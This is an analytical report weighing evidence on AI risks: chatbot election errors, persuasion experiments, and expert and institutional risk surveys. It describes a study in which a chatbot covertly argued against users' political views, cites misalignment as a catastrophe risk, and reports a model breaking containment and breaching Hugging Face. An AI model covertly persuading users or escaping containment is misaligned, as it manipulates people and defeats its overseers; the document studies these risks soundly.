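Chatbots can mislead voters even if nobody intends it. Before the midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good gave seven AI services common Google searches about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

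Other tests produced very different error rates. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, describes one that found problems in nearly a third of answers, and Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. The tests counted different things:

| Reported by | What counted as a problem | Rate |
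|---|---|---|
| Bode and Groome | Inaccurate answers about the time, place and manner of voting or who may vote | About 5–8% |
| Gardner | Answers about voting that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline | 5.9% |
| Gardner | Answers about voting that were wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Nix | Incomplete or outdated answers | Nearly a third |
| Wilkins | Basic errors in voter guides | Up to 48% |

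The 48% is the highest rate in that review, not the average, and an incomplete answer may still get a voter to the right place on the right day. For harm to voters, the 5.9% is the most useful figure. If each of the 8% of adults who consulted a chatbot had asked one question about voting logistics, the share who received a potentially misleading answer would be

0.08 × 0.059 ≈ 0.005, or about one adult in 200.

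Many people would not have asked such a question, others would have asked several, and some who got a wrong date would have seen the right one elsewhere, so the number who lost their chance to vote is probably much smaller.

The burden may also differ by language. In Gardner's figures, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

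### Changing minds in paid conversations

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers pay people to discuss an issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, then compare their opinions with those of a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used British political issues and found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than a written message from an AI. The message must therefore have moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

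People may also act on what a chatbot tells them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a persuasive conversation made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on opinions and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a study that measures only opinions could misjudge what people will do.

It is less clear that chatbots persuade better than older methods. Olejnik, in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, argues that a brief conversation can shift voters more than a professional campaign video, and can do so cheaply in any language. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested this by randomly assigning 5,267 people to a chatbot, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or a placebo. The chatbot did no better than the video. Olejnik's point about low cost is still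 fair, but a chatbot has to hold someone's attention for a whole conversation rather than for a minute or less.

### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

Paid experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens without that guarantee. The researchers built a chatbot service, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else used a normal version, and some had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

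Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, someone at the 50th percentile would move to about the 51st after the hidden persuasion and about the 64th after the open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, the hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

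The open conversation was therefore about ten times as effective, and the published figures show roughly why. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

Limited reach thus explains a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five arises because a passing mention persuades less than a proper discussion. The hidden conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

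Only a third of the group had encountered the subject after five weeks, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% still had not encountered it. Participants also rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade its users would risk losing them.

The experiment doesn't show that hidden persuasion is harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the one-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and a three-point shift would decide many elections. A company could also train a model to persuade rather than just instruct it to. But few people have firm opinions about a basic income, so views on abortion or immigration would probably be harder to change.

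Persuasion also differs from misinformation. The chatbot argued about a policy, and good arguments can correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. But Simon reports in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that some of the most persuasive models in research by Britain's AI Security Institute were among the least accurate.

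### Did AI change the midterms?

The election results don't suggest that AI ads worked well. Deck notes that groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the AI-generated ads, but Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the party lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

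This counts against the idea that a campaign can win an election just by running AI ads, but it doesn't measure the ads' effect, because nobody knows how people would have voted without them. The ads may have won Republicans a few votes in a year when they lost for other reasons, or the ads' strangeness may have put some voters off.

### Do people trust true information less?

If voters know that anyone can fake a video, they may stop believing real ones. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry about this as well as about voters falling for fakes. Their worry is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than a measured effect.

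Most of the World Economic Forum's evidence on information integrity also measures concern rather than harm. The Forum cites a survey in which 58% of people worldwide were concerned about telling true from false in online news, and research in which 87% of people in the United Kingdom worried that deepfakes would affect elections. Trust in news is also falling, but this could have many causes, including biased reporting and political polarization.

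To test directly whether deepfakes reduce trust in true information, researchers could show genuine footage to two randomly assigned groups, one of which had just seen several deepfakes. If that group more often called the real footage fake, deepfakes would have reduced trust, at least for a while. Researchers would then have to repeat the test over several years to see whether the effect lasts and grows. They would also have to check whether people had become worse at telling real from fake, because some extra suspicion is healthy when fakes are common.

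Asking a chatbot to check a suspicious video is unlikely to help much. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, chatbots consistently rejected false claims about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves.

### The dispute over second place

Critics of the high ranking argue that most false content is seen by a small group of people, most of them already committed to a cause, and that everyone else is hard to persuade. Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, adds that people are sceptical of political messages and that any new message has to compete for their attention. He compares the current alarm with the fear of microtargeting after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Many people then believed that personalised ads had swung the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election,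 but later research largely debunked that idea.

Defenders respond that trust erodes slowly, that short experiments miss this erosion, and that newer models are more persuasive. Recent evidence supports some of these arguments more than others.

The claim about newer models is partly right, since the choice of model seems to affect how persuasive a chatbot is. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots from four companies, and Velez and colleagues cite it as finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be the most persuasive. In their own test of single conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56, although that gap could be due to chance. But a more persuasive model doesn't make people bring up politics more often, and how often they did so also limited the hidden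 campaign.

The evidence on slow effects is mixed. Over two months, Velez and colleagues found no clear week-to-week growth in the effect on people's opinions of a single policy. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions changed no more. Trust in news or elections could still decline over ten years, and an eight-week experiment can't settle whether it will.

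The critics' claim about small audiences looks right for chatbots, since people rarely ask them about elections, but the chatbot data can't show whether it holds for social media. Most of these experiments also took place in the United States or Britain, and false information may do more damage in countries with few independent news outlets.

On balance, misinformation's second place in the two-year ranking is hard to justify by its measured effects on beliefs and votes. It ranks above armed conflict, whose victims are much easier to count. A respondent could still defend a high score by citing indirect effects, such as deeper polarization. Fourth place over ten years is easier to defend, because it depends more on a loss of trust that researchers have barely begun to measure.

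Simon largely agrees with the defenders about trust, but for a different reason. He thinks people could lose faith in elections because they believe politicians use AI to meddle in them, even if this rarely happens. If so, exaggerated warnings about AI disinformation could cause some of the harm.

### How much of the harm is due to AI?

Even a perfect measure of misinformation wouldn't show how much of it to blame on AI. Researchers would need to compare the harm with what would have happened if nobody had used AI:

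AI's share = (harm with AI − harm without AI) / harm with AI.

Nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred without AI. Suppose the Iranian operatives could have written 60 of their 100 stories without it. AI would then account for 40% of the stories, but for less than 40% of the harm if the other 40 stories appeared only in the smallest outlets.

It is often difficult to tell whether AI played a part. Franz and Ridout point out that many AI-generated political ads don't disclose that AI was used, because disclosure laws differ from state to state. A person may write a false story, translate it with a language model and post it on a platform whose recommendation system, also a form of AI, shows it to thousands of people. AI can also contribute to a deception without being used, as when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake.

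The Forum's definition of misinformation doesn't mention AI, so respondents have to decide for themselves how far AI is involved. One may be thinking of state television and another of deepfakes, and they may disagree about whether recommendation systems count as AI. A high score for misinformation is therefore a poor measure of how much AI-made falsehood worries them. Researchers would have to ask about that separately, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative did with its specialists.

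## What do AI specialists say when asked about each harm separately?

In one survey, 272 specialists assessed 24 AI risks one at a time and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The survey is one of the few that compare AI harms with one another instead of scoring AI as a whole. It counts both a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity as catastrophes, so its percentages cover outcomes of very different severity.

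### How the study worked

The survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which anonymous participants answer the same questions in several rounds, see one another's answers and may revise their own. It had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings, one another's written reasons and summaries of those reasons. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

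The 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT classification described earlier. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. They rated only the risks they said they had expertise in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, participants said "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland. They answered by dividing 100 points among five levels. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form:

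| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
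| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

The other seven are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic content, discrimination, violations of rights, and loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, participants had to use the highest level that any of them reached, so a risk counted as catastrophic if it reached that level on any one of the ten.

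Participants answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that participants may have imagined different policies.

### The results

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

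| Risk | Raters | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
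| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" is broader and covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system that pursues goals nobody wanted. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems.

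The average severity multiplies each level by its share of the points and adds up the results, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains. For example, a risk with 20% of the points on level 2, 30% each on levels 3 and 4, and 20% on level 5 has an average severity of

0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.5.

The first and fifth risks in the table differ by only 0.05 points, so the order of the first five means little. The average also doesn't show how likely the worst outcome is. The risk in the example averages 3.5 and has a 20% chance of catastrophe, but a risk with half its points on level 3 and half on level 4 has the same average and no chance of catastrophe.

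Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe gives a different top five. AI misalignment, in which a system acts against the goals of its designers or users, had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above false information. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the five risks in the table as the most probable, but false information is in the table only because of its average severity.

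Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: the three in the table with 11% or 12%, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed above 5%. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the chance from power centralization fell less. One participant said this was because the companies developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical fixes can't easily change.

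Participants considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged information, finance and national security to be the most exposed sectors.

### Severity and concern

In a separate question, all participants, whatever their expertise, chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). "Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised falsehoods leave people without a shared set of facts. Little more than a quarter of the panel chose even the top risk, so AI specialists disagree a good deal about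 priorities.

Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem more striking, or that the severity scale doesn't measure everything that worries people. The second explanation is convincing, because none of the ten kinds of harm covers loneliness, dependence or the loss of a skill. A participant who expected millions of people to become emotionally dependent on chatbots would have had trouble fitting that harm into any of them. The same would be true of the World Economic Forum's scenario in which people lose their sense of purpose.

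Some participants also counted harms that a category's definition excluded. "False information" excludes deliberate disinformation, yet one participant justified their rating by citing the cost of scams, and another by citing governments that use falsehoods to stay in power. If specialists do this with the definitions in front of them, the Forum's respondents probably do it too.

### Why the percentages can't be added up

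One disaster can count under several risks. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, and terrorists use it to design a virus that kills two million people. That would count as a catastrophe under competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities. Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls competitive dynamics an "instrumental risk" that creates other risks.

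The chance of at least one catastrophe from the five risks in the table therefore depends on how much they overlap. If every catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%. If no two risks ever led to catastrophe together, it would be the sum of the five, 89.9%. If they were independent, it would be

1 − 0.785 × 0.834 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.872 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The study can't show which of these is closest. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures for this reason. A University of Queensland press release (2026) nevertheless attributes a single figure to co-author Michael Noetel, "at least a 10 per cent probability" of catastrophic outcomes from AI. The "at least" makes this compatible with the results, but participants never estimated a probability for AI as a whole.

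### What counts as a catastrophe?

An outcome could count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study and still fall short of the World Economic Forum's threshold for a global risk. A million deaths would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but the study's other threshold, $100 billion in losses, is less than 0.1% of one year's world output, and those losses could build up over five years.

Several participants noticed the problem. One pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, this would count as a catastrophe even if society were flourishing. Others thought AI had already passed the threshold, because they put the cost of AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks above $20 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over five years.

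The employers' forecast that AI would displace 9 million jobs by 2030 leads to a similar result. If each job cost its holder only $12,000 in lost pay, the total would be

9,000,000 × $12,000 = $108 billion.

Anyone who accepted that forecast and applied the threshold literally should have rated an unemployment catastrophe very likely. The panel estimated the probability at 11% with mitigations, so most participants were probably thinking of something much worse than a $100 billion loss.

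This confusion is likely because the scale's entry for catastrophic financial loss combines the figure of $100 billion with the words "economic collapse". Participants who went by the number would give a higher probability than those who went by the words. The published average of 21.5% mixes the two readings, so it is impossible to say exactly which event it refers to.

Saeri and colleagues discuss other weaknesses of the scale. After a pilot test with six experts, they raised the lower limit of the catastrophic level from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. But they left the upper limit of the severe level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any level. They also doubt that the entries within a level are equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The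 infrastructure column gives several countries without power as an example of a catastrophe but sets no minimum duration, so a blackout of a few hours might qualify.

News reports can omit these details. Axios reported that the experts saw roughly a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities to make weapons, or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". Mass death is one way to reach the catastrophic level, but the study doesn't show how much of the 21% comes from experts who expected deaths rather than financial losses.

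Neil Thompson, a co-author of the study, argues that risks at this level would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation, according to MIT Sloan. That would be true of a 10% chance of a million deaths, but it is less obvious for a 10% chance of $100 billion in fraud spread over five years and many countries. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief rather than real-world frequencies, and note that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below 10%.

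### Are the specialists too worried?

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other participants presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to volunteer for such a study and may also be more likely to choose AI risk as a career. Participants then rated only their own fields, so the people scoring each risk had already decided it was worth studying. The researchers acknowledge all these limitations.

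*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many people with strong machine-learning skills have had little exposure to AI safety research. A panel of ordinary AI engineers might therefore have given lower numbers, but that wouldn't prove that the specialists exaggerate. The specialists may be more worried because they know more about the subject, or they may have studied it because they were already worried.

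The estimates may also be biased because the participants are specialists, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters did. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

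However, the tournaments' threshold was about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study, and a large financial loss wouldn't have met it. Someone could consistently believe that there is a 20% chance of $100 billion in damage and a 0.1% chance of 800 million deaths. The gap between the two results therefore doesn't measure how much the specialists overestimate the risk, if they do.

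A forecast with a lower threshold would make a better comparison. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", and cite a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is fairly weak support, because it allows a tenfold difference, so a forecast of 2% would count as agreeing with the panel's 20%.

The participants also answered before the AI developments of 2026. According to Axios, an OpenAI model broke containment in July and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The panel might now be more or less concerned about dangerous capabilities, depending on whether its members expected such an incident.

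### How much of the harm would happen anyway?

When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate it with every risk only because it is becoming part of almost everything.

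One of the study's participants asked whether "harm" meant the total harm or the difference from a world without AI, which the instructions didn't specify. Suppose criminals steal $120 billion over five years with the help of AI but would have stolen $90 billion without it. The total passes the catastrophe threshold, but the $30 billion that AI added falls into the gap in the scale.

Slattery's comments to Burnham partly answer such criticism. He says the study is meant to show which risks experts consider worth attention now, not to predict the future with certainty. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, since the same ambiguity affects all 24 risks, but it defends the 10% threshold in the study's main finding less well.

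### What do AI researchers in general think?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a much broader group, namely researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest wave, from 2024. The results for individual harms below come from the larger October 2023 wave, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers.

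Respondents said how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was high for several of them:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
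| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

According to AI Impacts, more than half of respondents chose one of these two answers for six of the eleven scenarios, and at least a third did for each of the others. The question sets no threshold for harm, so a researcher can think deepfakes deserve substantial concern because they are common, even if few do serious damage. The 86% here and the 12.8% for false information in the Delphi study are therefore answers to very different questions.

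The survey is better known for its questions about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, to which the median respondent gave a 5% chance. The median was 10% for one version of the question. Some versions set no time limit and one asked about the next 100 years, so none of these figures can be compared with a probability for 2030. About 68% of respondents expected good outcomes from human-level AI to be more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

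Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the survey's framing and funding. AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has also supported campaigns about existential risks from AI, and some researchers suspect that this influenced the questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to doubts about the extinction result by noting that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions on such outcomes, and that four different wordings produced similar answers. A single badly worded question is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but it remains possible that worried researchers were more willing to take part.

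### Forecasts of specific events

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks experts about events that people can check later. In a report on the panel by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 (Live Science, September 2026).

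A 60% chance by 2040 doesn't rule out success in 2026, so one early result can't show that the forecast was bad. But the question was specific enough that the answer can be checked without first arguing about what terms like "dangerous capabilities" or "severe" mean. Researchers could ask equally specific questions about harm, such as how likely it is that US unemployment will exceed 10% before 2031.

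Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averages from this panel and from the Delphi study therefore don't represent a consensus. The Delphi participants disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Most of the panel's forecasts were also far more modest than those of AI company leaders, who warned that superintelligence was close.

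Even answers to specific questions can mislead if a summary changes what was asked. The panel asked its members what percentage of them would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute then presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of members will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that most of them will.

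### Experts and the public

Experts and the public disagree most clearly about jobs. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the views of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts. 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The two groups were much closer on false information. About two-thirds of the public and 70% of the experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

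Pew found its experts mainly through AI conferences, so they resemble the researchers in the AI Impacts survey more than the risk specialists in the Delphi study. Many build AI for a living, which may make them both better informed about what it can do and more inclined to expect good results.

### What agrees after allowing for the differences?

The surveys differ in almost every respect that could affect the answers:

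| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Period | Threshold for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPS | Up to 1,105 leaders and specialists | Likely impact, from 1 to 7 | 2 and 10 years | A significant share of world GDP, population or natural resources |
| Delphi study | 34 to 163 AI risk specialists per risk | Chance of each of five levels of harm | 5 years | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or an equivalent |
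| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Concern that a scenario deserves | 30 years | None |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | AI experts | Chance of a specific event | Varies | The event itself |
| Pew | AI experts and US adults | Expected effect on jobs | 20 years | None |

Respondents expressed concern about false information in every survey that covered it. Those in the World Economic Forum's survey ranked misinformation 4th among risks over the next ten years, and in the AI Impacts table it worried more researchers than any other scenario. In the Delphi results, however, specialists put the chance of catastrophe from false information below that from weapons, misalignment or power centralization. They seem to see it as a widespread problem that is less likely to become a disaster, which fits the modest effects researchers have measured so far.

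Specialists and AI researchers also share concerns about power and inequality. The Delphi panel ranked power centralization second among its top concerns, and over 70% of AI researchers thought authoritarian control and economic inequality deserved at least substantial concern. The Forum's network seems somewhat less worried, as it ranked the concentration of strategic resources and technologies 11th among ten-year risks. But that item also covers resources unrelated to AI, and respondents may have counted the power of AI companies under adverse outcomes of AI instead.

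There is less agreement about jobs. The Delphi panel thought inequality and unemployment had a serious chance of causing catastrophe but didn't rank this risk among the five most severe, and Pew's experts were much less pessimistic than the public. Part of the difference may come from the time periods considered, since AI could change hiring only slowly until 2030 and still eliminate many jobs by the mid-2040s.

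The Delphi study adds most to the Forum's ranking on weapons and loss of control. The Forum's survey doesn't measure how much loss of control contributed to AI's 5th place, but the Delphi panel rated misalignment separately and gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, not far below weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control, which no other item in the Forum's survey covers, is therefore a major worry at least among people who study AI risk.

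The periods are harder to reconcile. If the risk from dangerous capabilities were the same every year, a 21.5% chance over five years would imply

1 − 0.785^(2/5) ≈ 0.09, or 9%, over two years, and

1 − 0.785^(10/5) ≈ 0.38, or 38%, over ten.

A 9% chance of catastrophe within two years seems too high for a risk that the Forum's respondents ranked 30th, even with a threshold as low as $100 billion. The specialists may be more worried about the near future than the Forum's respondents, or they may expect most of the danger to arrive close to 2030. Saeri and colleagues asked about only one period, so their results fit either explanation. In a future round, they could ask the same participants about 2028 and 2036 as well, to test whether specialists share the Forum's view that most of the harm from AI is still some years away.

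## How do other risk surveys and governments define and rank AI?

AI ranks from 1st to 17th in other surveys that also cover war, climate change and financial crises. Insurance experts put it first in AXA's 2026 survey, and the companies, brokers and insurance staff who answered Allianz's survey put it second. In the first United Nations survey, in 2024, it came 17th of 28. Each survey defines AI risk and counts answers differently, so these groups' views may be closer than their rankings. The UK government's main risk chart doesn't include AI.

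### The surveys side by side

The United Nations (2024) ran the survey most like the Forum's for its first *Global Risk Report*, and kept 1,111 responses from February to May 2024. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, then how severe the impact would be if it occurred. The Forum stopped asking those two questions separately in 2021.

The other two organisations are insurers. Allianz (2026) surveyed 3,338 people in October and November 2025 for its Risk Barometer, which covers the year ahead. Each person chose an industry they knew well and named up to three risks they considered most important. For AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts and 24,000 members of the public, who ranked 20 risks by their potential impact on society. Respondents to an earlier edition chose their top five risks,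 according to Claims Journal (2024).

| Survey | Name of the AI item | Who answers | Period | Format | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 report | "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" | Leaders and specialists in the Forum's network | 2 and 10 years | Average of scores from 1 to 7 | 30th and 5th of 33 |
| United Nations, 2024 | "Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies" | Risk specialists, civil society, business, governments and UN staff | To 2050 | Likelihood and severity scores, combined | 17th of 28 |
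| Allianz, 2026 | "Artificial intelligence (e.g., implementation challenges, liability exposures, misinformation / disinformation)" | Customers, brokers, trade organisations and Allianz's own staff | 1 year | Up to three choices | 2nd of 20 |
| AXA, 2026, experts | "AI and big data" | Mostly insurance experts | 5 to 10 years | Ranking by potential impact on society | 1st of 20 |
| AXA, 2026, public | "AI and big data" | Adults in 19 countries | 5 to 10 years | Ranking by potential impact on society | 2nd of 20 |

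None of these organisations chose its respondents for their knowledge of AI. Allianz calls its respondents "risk management experts", but they include underwriters and claims staff from its own offices. The experts in AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* came from the company and its professional networks. They probably know a good deal about what companies pay out for, but that doesn't make them experts on what AI systems will be able to do in ten years.

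### Is 17th place out of date?

The UN's ranking of AI in 17th place dates from early 2024, and concern has grown since. For the second edition of its survey, published in September 2026, the UN surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries and found that worries about AI and frontier technologies had risen "sharply". allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) reports that AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. Two years earlier, they had made the top ten only in parts of Asia and in North Africa.

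AI didn't have far to climb. The UN combines likelihood and severity into a single "importance" score, and AI's was 31.0, against 32.6 for the risk in tenth place and 37.2 for inaction on climate change in first. The scores are too high to be the sum of two ratings out of 7, so the UN presumably multiplies them. If the two ratings were about equal, each was roughly

√31.0 ≈ 5.57 for AI and √32.6 ≈ 5.71 for tenth place.

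A rise of about 0.14 points on both scales would therefore have moved AI up seven places. Scores in the middle of this list are as close together as those at the bottom of the Forum's two-year list.

The UN survey also asked when each risk would do significant harm to a large part of humanity. In 2024, 42% of respondents expected this from AI and frontier technologies in one to seven years, a higher share than for any other risk. 84% thought misinformation was already doing such harm. Respondents to the Forum's survey likewise see misinformation as a problem now and AI as one that will become serious later. The UN's respondents seem to expect serious harm from AI sooner, though, since the one-to-seven-year period ends in 2031.

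Respondents also doubted that international institutions could cope. In 2024 they rated those institutions' preparedness for AI and frontier technologies at 4.1 out of 7, slightly below the average of 4.3 for all risks. In the newer survey, AI ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). The UN has an interest in this result, because a finding that the world is badly prepared supports its case for more cooperation between governments. That is less of a concern for AI's rank as a risk, which doesn't depend on the preparedness answers.

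Surveys with several measures can also lead to different headlines. allAfrica's headline calls major war the most feared risk, but the article reports that respondents still rated inaction on climate change the most important. War had risen 16 places in the ranking for imminence. A reader who compares "the UN ranking" with the Forum's needs to know which measure the UN ranking uses.

### What does "AI" mean on each list?

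Allianz found that its respondents worried about three kinds of AI risk: operational problems such as errors that spread through automated processes, legal liability, and damage to a company's reputation. These do not include mass unemployment or loss of control over AI. A company would suffer an AI loss in Allianz's sense if it spent millions on a customer-service system that never worked, or if customers sued it because its software turned them down unfairly. Both losses would fall far below the Forum's threshold for a global risk.

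Allianz reports that 44% of respondents thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and 19% thought the opposite. These figures come from 1,084 of the survey's 3,338 participants, or 32%. The same share chose AI as a top risk, so the two groups are probably the same people. If so, those who named AI among their three biggest risks were more than twice as likely to think it was doing their industry more good than harm as to think the opposite. They were listing something they have to manage, and could still be glad to have it.

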